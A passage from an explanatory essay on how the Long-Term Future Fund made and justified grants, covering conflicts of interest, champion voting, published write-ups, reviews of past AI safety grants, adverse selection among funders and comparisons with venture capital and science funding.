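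CEA's review therefore changed who paid in these three cases, but did not stop the projects from getting money. That may have been good for everyone involved, since the fund's donors did not pay for grants that CEA had not approved, and the private donors were free to spend their own money as they liked. But private donors do not have to explain their grants, and the managers' recommendations may have helped to attract them. One of the most detailed public justifications of the round was for the olympiad grant, which the fund's donors did not pay for.

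Donors who disliked a manager's judgement could criticise it or stop giving. The managers were volunteers, so nobody could cut their pay. Sometimes the managers asked for a check themselves. Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues report that they asked the executive director of EA Funds to look quickly over their decisions on the EAIF's grants from May to August 2021. The director thought that only a very few grants might fall below the bar. A quick look could catch an obvious mistake, but it would not give the director the knowledge that a grant's champion had gained from investigating the project.

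### When the champion knows the applicant

Under the April 2019 procedure, members abstained from scoring an application if they had a conflict of interest, but a manager with personal ties to an applicant could still be the grant's main supporter. Habryka recommended $20,000 for Connor Flexman, who lived in the same group house, and admitted having seen no concrete evidence of Flexman's competence that an outsider could verify. Zhu recommended $30,000 for Anand Srinivasan, with whom Zhu had co-founded a software company. Both disclosed these ties in their write-ups.

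In February 2020 Habryka published a draft conflict-of-interest policy in *Request for Feedback*. CEA's existing rules covered a narrower set of conflicts, such as applications from a manager's current employer or one they had left within the past year. The draft added rules for the LTFF, whose managers often knew applicants socially.

Habryka was reluctant to rely on recusal, in which the conflicted manager takes no part in the decision. If the only manager who understands a project has to withdraw, the others must either reject it or take that manager's word for it, in which case their votes mainly reflect trust in the person who is not supposed to be voting. In such cases the fund sought more references but usually still counted the vote of a manager with a weak conflict. Habryka suggested making this official by giving the vote less weight.

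Reducing or removing the vote of a champion with a conflict of interest doesn't remove the champion's influence on other people's votes. Suppose the champion gives a grant 5, two colleagues each give it 2, and the grant needs an average of 2.5 to pass. It passes with an average of 3 if the champion's vote counts fully, just passes with 2.6 if that vote counts for half, and fails with 2 if the champion withdraws. But if the colleagues each give it 4 because the champion has vouched for the applicant, it passes under all three rules.

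Critics wanted stricter rules. One thought it obvious that a close friendship should require recusal. Habryka was unsure, and preferred to disclose friendships for a while and let donors judge whether they had led to bad grants. An anonymous poster agreed that leaving colleagues to rely on a recused manager's word would be a very bad outcome, but thought the fund was responsible for finding a process that avoided it. The poster also noted that the draft had no procedure for when several members had to recuse themselves from a decision.

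Hobbs suggested following the Australian Public Service, where officials disclose conflicts to a senior manager, who decides how to handle them and keeps a confidential record. This would protect the privacy of friends and partners, and someone other than the champion would make the decision. But donors would have to trust the senior manager. Another participant compared the LTFF to a publicly traded company, whose investors depend on disclosure in a way that a private company's owners do not.

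Better conflict rules would not have helped applicants whom nobody on the committee knew. A commenter on the April 2019 post regretted that knowing or living near a grantmaker seemed to be key to getting a grant. Habryka, who had never interacted directly with about six of the grantees, replied that this overstated the role of personal acquaintance. But references from trusted people mattered a good deal, and Habryka had rejected some promising plans because checking the applicants would have taken too long. Properly checking a stranger could take five to ten extra hours. Doing this for every plausible applicant would have added 250 to 500 hours to a round that had already taken about 80 hours of administration and meetings.

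The same concern came up after the August 2019 round, in a discussion that included the question *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*. One participant, who knew AI safety researchers mainly through their public writing, would have chosen very different people from those on the fund's list. The managers may have had better private information or favoured their own networks, and an outsider cannot easily tell which without the reasons for each choice.

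### Checking reasons or results

Adam Gleave argued in December 2020 that accountability requires legibility, meaning that outsiders can use public information to follow and check the reasons for a grant. If donors cannot tell a good reason from a bad one, they can only decide whether to trust the manager. One reply was that the fund could evaluate the results later instead. Managers could then support projects whose merits they could not explain in public, and those who write persuasively would have no advantage over those with better judgement.

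Results are a poor substitute in the short term, because even dozens of hits-based grants may not reveal whether a manager has good judgement. Someone also has to evaluate the results, and in 2019 Habryka said that the LTFF did not have time for proper follow-ups and expected to review past grants mainly when grantees applied again. Habryka thought this would cover many of them, but grantees whose projects collapsed are probably less likely to reapply, so the fund would tend to learn most about the grants that went well.

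When the funds publish their reasons for a grant, readers can challenge those reasons at once, but this creates the pressure towards safer grants that Habryka complained about in 2020. Having one member sign each write-up reduces this pressure a little, because the other members do not have to defend a case they do not believe, though it also concentrates the criticism on the signer.

### Shorter reports

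Several readers worried about this in April 2019. Most of the questions fell to Habryka, who was unpaid. One commenter predicted that harsh comments would make people less willing to become grantmakers, even less willing to publish their reasons, and least willing of all to argue about them. Another suggested paying someone to answer questions. Habryka was happy with the reception overall and did not think pay would make much difference.

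Managers mostly blamed a lack of time for short and delayed write-ups. In November 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund published only short explanations because of internal restructuring, fundraising and other commitments, and Habryka planned to add more detail within weeks. In the fund's *April 2020* (2020), Habryka reported that the longer write-ups had still not appeared, partly because of the pandemic. Habryka was also spending less time on the fund because of waning excitement about what it could achieve.

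When the EAIF published its detailed report in May 2021, one reader was glad that the LTFF's approach was catching on. But the EAIF, like the LTFF, did not keep it up for long. Daniel and colleagues shortened the next report because, they said, detailed reports took time away from making grants.

At the LTFF, Bergal dropped the requirement for detailed reports and allowed some grants to go unreported, defending both decisions as a way to make more good grants. The fund does gain if a manager can investigate another promising application in the time it takes to explain an old one. But without those explanations, donors have no way to check whether the extra grants were good.

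A former manager of the fund objected to money moving within existing social circles with little supervision. Reporting lets donors see such connections. In the April 2019 write-ups, the managers disclosed that Habryka lived with one grantee and that Zhu had started a company with another. By 2023, most applications had one primary evaluator and the chair as second reader, so if a grant went unreported, only those two people might know in detail why it was made.

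The Long-Term Future Fund later published fictionalised examples of grants, in a series it began in 2023. *The Grant Decision Boundary* continued the series with examples based on grants the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected over six months. These examples let the managers be open about borderline cases without embarrassing applicants, and showed donors roughly what more money would buy. But nobody can check whether a fictional grant worked, or ask the manager who championed it about a conflict of interest.

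Giving What We Can plans to evaluate the LTFF's successor. The evaluation could give donors an outside opinion of Lundin's judgement, but the new fund will have had only a few months to produce results by then.

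## What is known about the quality of the AI safety grants

In the Long-Term Future Fund's December 2020 question session, Adam Gleave suggested looking back at grants that managers had scored very differently, to learn whether the fund should be "more consensus driven" or should fund anything that excited at least one manager. The fund has since closed, and nobody has published the result of such a test.

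### What the test would need

To study disagreement between managers, the fund would need the scores they gave at the time, because anyone scoring a grant afterwards would know how it had turned out. Many later grants may have few scores to compare, because by 2023 most applications had only a primary evaluator and the chair as second reader, and a grant scored by only one person couldn't be used.

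Somebody who does not know the scores would also have to judge the results, since a grant's champions and opponents have a reason to see results that prove them right. Even then, success can be hard to recognise. *Universal Paperclips*, a game about an AI that makes paperclips, had more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. In 2024, two people who worked on the fund disagreed about the game in the comments on *Review of Past Grants*, a critical forum post by an outsider. One knew of nobody who had gone into technical AI safety because of the game. The other knew several people who had picked up safety ideas from it, and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000.

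Forecasts written before a grant would make its quality easier to judge later. But Oliver Habryka, who had made forecasts for the online forum LessWrong, usually needed at least five to ten hours to create a useful set. Habryka also thought it would take a lot of time to get five "relatively disagreeable" people to agree on what to measure. Another participant in the 2020 session suggested a quicker option, which was to forecast whether a trusted person outside the fund would rate the grant at least 7 out of 10 a year later.

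Studying past grants can answer only half of Gleave's question, and the other half depends on what happened to rejected applicants. If the disputed grants did badly, the fund should have listened more to its doubters. But an application with one 5 and four 0s would have failed under the average-score rule, so it would not be among the grants. To learn whether champions should have had more power, somebody would have to follow the projects that champions wanted and the fund refused. Some of these found money elsewhere, but they were probably better than the other rejected projects, or at least better connected.

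The small number of grants also limits what a study could detect. Suppose that one in 20 disputed grants is a great success, compared with one in 50 of the grants everyone liked. A researcher would need about 590 grants of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, but the LTFF made only about 820 grants in nine years. Comparing how often grantees did what they had promised would take only about 100 grants of each kind, if the rates were 40% and 60%. The fund could perhaps have run that second test, but it would not show whether disputed grants are more likely to be great successes.

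### Five grants from April 2019

The April 2019 round included several speculative grants to people doing AI safety work outside established organisations. The managers' individual scores are not public, so outsiders cannot tell which of these grants a stricter rule would have blocked.

Alex Turner, a third-year PhD student in computer science, received $30,000 to spend more time on AI safety. Turner had designed a way to limit an AI's side effects by penalising actions that change how well it could pursue other goals. Habryka, who recommended the grant, liked how Turner worked but thought this line of research was very unlikely to make much progress on the central problems. Several researchers Habryka trusted were more enthusiastic. Without their endorsement, Habryka would probably not have recommended the grant, or would have recommended a smaller one.

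Turner published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2020 and 2021. The first tested the side-effects method in more complex environments. The second, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, proved that in many simplified decision problems, keeping options open is the best strategy for most goals. Turner finished the PhD and later joined Google DeepMind. By academic standards this is a clear success, though Turner later warned against using the 2021 theorem to predict how trained AI systems will behave. The grant's contribution is harder to estimate, because Turner already had a teaching assistantship that paid for the PhD. The money bought research time but probably did not decide whether Turner became a researcher. The success also can't be credited only to one manager's judgement, since Habryka had deferred to other people on the research itself.

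Alex Zhu's three recommendations, all for independent researchers, depended much more on personal assessment. Nikhil Kunapuli was using biology and the study of complex systems to better understand safety concepts, such as how a system can explore without doing damage. Anand Srinivasan wanted to make it possible to prove what a given AI system can and cannot represent internally. David Girardo was working on the mathematics of abstraction. Zhu gave nearly the same reasons for each grant, saying that the research directions were promising and that Zhu learned a lot about AI safety from every conversation with the grantee.

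Girardo also had a recommendation from a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment. Zhu's past business partnership with Srinivasan created a conflict of interest, but it also gave Zhu far more evidence about how Srinivasan worked than a stranger could have had. In *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (2022), a guest manager on the fund wrote that conflicts of interest often go together with the local knowledge needed for a good decision.

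Zhu wrote that MIRI researchers would assess the quality of all three projects. This would have been a useful check on a champion's judgement, although a MIRI researcher had already endorsed Girardo. MIRI does not appear to have published an assessment, and there is little public evidence of what the three grants produced. The projects may have failed, or the work may have stayed in private notes and conversations.

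Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos explaining AI safety, received $39,000. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Nuño Sempere, 2021) found that his videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, while the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated the cost at about seven cents a view. Miles also had income from supporters, so the grant was only partly responsible for these views, but Sempere thought that even 30 cents a view would have been cheap.

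Interest in AI was growing anyway, and nobody knows how many views the channel would have had without the grant. Sempere thought that the grant's value depended mainly on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society. In the 2024 discussion, one participant knew of people who traced their decision to work on AI safety to Miles's videos. This is better evidence than a view count, but the participant gave no number. The LTFF's managers remained convinced enough to renew the grant in November 2020, despite the fund's higher bar for renewals, and to give Miles another $121,575 in 2023 for a year of videos, podcasts and community building.

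### Reviews of more than one grant

Miles was one of 23 grantees in Sempere's review, which is still the most systematic public look at how the fund's grants turned out. It covered the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, so every grantee had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched Google and two online forums for each grantee, aiming to get most of the value of a full evaluation in a fraction of the time. He left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

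| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

*Sempere's verdicts on 23 grants.*

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30 to 40%, but in his own table 11 of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, and they received 40% of the money. The 48% figure counts the six grants with very little information as failures. If all six succeeded, the rate would be 74%. Sempere at first assumed that grantees with no online presence had produced nothing, but after following up with some of them he learned that their work was unpublished or hard to find.

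He judged each grant by whether it achieved its stated purpose or, if the plan had changed, something about as valuable. An ambitious project could therefore count as a failure even if it did more good than a modest one that counted as a success. He made every judgement himself and published only two in detail, because he feared hurting grantees who had taken reasonable risks. The sample also included projects that were not AI research, such as a community centre in Moscow.

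Opinions differed on whether the results were good. Sempere was partly disappointed, though he thought they might show that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One reader thought that so many successes meant the fund was taking too little. Both reactions make sense, because a fund that practises hits-based giving should care mostly about the size of its best results, which Sempere did not try to measure. One grant could have produced nearly all the value in the table.

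He also observed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to succeed significantly more often. This bears on how much to trust a champion, because a committee can see a track record as easily as one manager can. If track records predict success this well, the fund may need personal conviction less often than its philosophy implied. But if most of the great successes come from people with no record yet, comparing ordinary success rates would miss them.

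Giving What We Can spent more time on the fund but less on its results. Its researchers spent an average of about ten working days on each organisation for *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), including planning and correspondence. They concluded that the LTFF had high-quality applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them, and recommended it to donors. But they wanted more, better and more varied records of the managers' reasoning, and faster replies. Poor records would also hinder Gleave's test, because a later evaluator could not check what a champion had expected.

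Giving What We Can found no clear reason to prefer either the LTFF or the Longtermism Fund, which is run by the advisory group Longview Philanthropy. Longview's fund deliberately chose grants that a wide range of donors could understand, so this was a rare comparison between that approach and one that relied more on fund managers' own views. But Giving What We Can mainly compared the funds' processes and the apparent quality of their grants, and two researchers with a week each could hardly have measured the grants' long-term effects.

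*Review of Past Grants*, written by an outsider in June 2024, starts from a grant that had visibly failed. In July 2022, the LTFF gave Lone Pine Games $100,000 for a video game about the stop-button problem, the difficulty of building an AI that will let people switch it off. Almost two years later, the reviewer could find no sign of the game. The grant's primary evaluator agreed that it looked bad in retrospect and would probably not make it again, but added that most early-stage projects of this kind fail. Another person involved with the fund believed that the developer had put in the promised hours.

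The author reported finding many similar cases, some of them worse, but did not list them. Anyone who looks for failures in a hits-based fund will always find some, so these cases cannot show whether the fund failed too often. A member of the fund's team asked for the list to check it against grantees' six-monthly progress reports. The team member said that the fund had commissioned some retrospective evaluation before but had been unhappy with the results, and that such evaluation ought to be a priority for the rest of that year. EA Funds does not appear to have published a retrospective evaluation before the LTFF closed.

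Money was one obstacle to evaluating the grants. A commenter suggested spending 2% of the grant budget on an outside evaluator, which would have come to about $700,000 over the life of the LTFF. That would have paid for several thorough reviews or about 16 average grants. The successor fund has promised to include impact assessments in its quarterly reports, and EA Funds expected to publish the first before the end of 2026.

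### What insiders thought

Asya Bergal, looking back in 2023 as the departing chair, thought that the fund had probably done a good deal of good. Bergal named seven public grantees as examples of "great" grants:

- Manifold Markets, a site where people bet on future events
- AXRP, a podcast of interviews with AI safety researchers
- Robert Miles
- the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters and experts estimated the chances of human extinction
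- David Krueger, an academic AI researcher
- Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment
- SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors

Bergal had seen far more applications and progress reports than any outsider, but had also run the fund being judged. The list omits the managers' scores and the name of each grant's champion, so it cannot show that a committee would have missed these projects. Other funders might have paid for some of them instead. *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, written by a guest manager, concludes that evaluating a grant made less difference than it first seemed, because another grantmaker would probably have approved the best grants.

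Jonas Vollmer agreed with some of the public criticism of the April 2019 round. He would not say which grants he thought were poor, because naming them publicly might harm the recipients, but he believed the fund had since made changes that would prevent such mistakes.

Insiders name the successes and describe the failures only in general terms. This is considerate, but donors who read only the names will get too favourable an impression. According to the fund's report on January 2022 to April 2023, 52 grantees who received a total of $1.41 million asked not to appear in public reports. The fund made 327 grants in that period, so outsiders also cannot evaluate roughly one in six of them.

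### Projects that other funders turned down

A funder who decides alone also risks adverse selection. If other grantmakers have already funded the best projects, or have rejected a project for good reasons that they keep private, the remaining applicants will be worse than they look.

Suppose that 20 of 100 projects are good, and that an established fund approves 70% of the good ones and 10% of the poor ones. It makes 22 grants, 14 of them good, which leaves 6 good projects and 72 poor ones. If a second funder with the same skill then judges the remaining applicants independently, only about 37% of its grants will be good, compared with 64% of the first fund's. The second funder might blame its own judgement for this difference, which arises only because it chose from the projects the first fund had rejected.

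*Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch Zhang, 2023) describes real cases with the details disguised. One academic proposed an approach to safety research that looked new until a scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang it was a common line of inquiry. Another applicant had received an earlier research grant and produced neither results nor an explanation. In other cases Zhang found credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data or broken contracts. Several donors said they had funded projects because they were sure the LTFF would do so and they could act faster. The LTFF had already rejected some of those projects.

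Funders often cannot publish their reasons for rejecting a project. They may have learned them in confidence, and a public rejection could harm the applicant or lead other funders to copy one person's opinion. A new funder therefore cannot easily tell whether others rejected a project for plagiarism, misunderstood it, or never saw it.

A committee offers some protection, because any member may know the private reason. In one of Zhang's examples, an application sounded promising to Zhang, who learned of rumours about the applicant only because another manager mentioned them. If each manager independently has a 20% chance of knowing about a serious problem, one manager deciding alone will miss it 80% of the time, two will both miss it 64% of the time, and five will all miss it 33% of the time. The LTFF lost some of this protection when it moved from a full committee to a primary evaluator and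 the chair, unless the evaluator asked around.

A single decision-maker can get much of what a committee provides by asking other funders before making a grant. By 2023 the LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had been sharing information about applicants fairly regularly for about a year. Austin, who worked at Manifund, a platform for independent regrantors, had checked with other funders on only about 2 of 20 grants, mostly for fear of bothering them. One commenter objected to private sharing because one adviser's subjective opinion could spread among funders without the applicant ever hearing it. Sharing would also make the funders' mistakes more alike, which defeats the purpose of having several funders.

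Caution can also delay or block funding for good projects. Zhang was still investigating concerns about one applicant's history when another grantmaker funded the project, apparently without the same checks. As far as Zhang could later tell, none of the concerns came true. Austin gave a stronger example. Manifold, one of the successes on Bergal's list, had looked "pretty sketchy" when it first sought money, and two other programmes had turned it down before the writer Scott Alexander backed it.

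Austin thought the best projects were much better than the worst ones were bad, and used two hypothetical sets of 100 projects to show why this matters. In the first, one project does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest do nothing, so funding them all would produce a net gain of 600. In the second, two projects do 1,000 units of good each but three do 1,000 units of harm each, so funding them all would produce a net loss of 1,000. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, pointed out that a startup investor can lose only the money invested, whereas a bad grant for public outreach can damage a whole field.

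### Champions in venture capital and science

Venture capitalists also look for rare successes among projects that most people doubt. In *Catching Outliers*, Andrey Malenko, Ramana Nanda and colleagues reported that many of the largest and most successful venture capital firms let one enthusiastic partner push through an investment in a very young company, but used more conventional majority or unanimous votes for later-stage companies.

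This is some support for the LTFF's philosophy, since most of its grants were small and early, and it held renewals to a higher standard. But successful firms that use champions may not owe their success to them. Venture capitalists also learn within several years whether a company has become valuable, and a partner who keeps choosing badly will lose money and, eventually, influence. The LTFF's managers had no comparable measure of success, and nobody has shown which of them chose well. Kaufman's point about harm applies here too.

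Some science funders give reviewers a "golden ticket" to fund one proposal even if the other reviewers dislike it. The Danish Villum Foundation uses them in its Villum Experiment programme for unconventional research, as Thomas Sinkjær of the foundation described in *Nature* in 2018. Each reviewer has only one ticket and so has to choose a favourite, which the LTFF's scoring did not require. The Villum reviewers also do not know who the applicants are, which makes it hard to favour a friend. The LTFF could hardly have kept applicants anonymous, because its managers were often judging the person more than the project. For example, Zhu's case for the three independent researchers rested largely on conversations with them.
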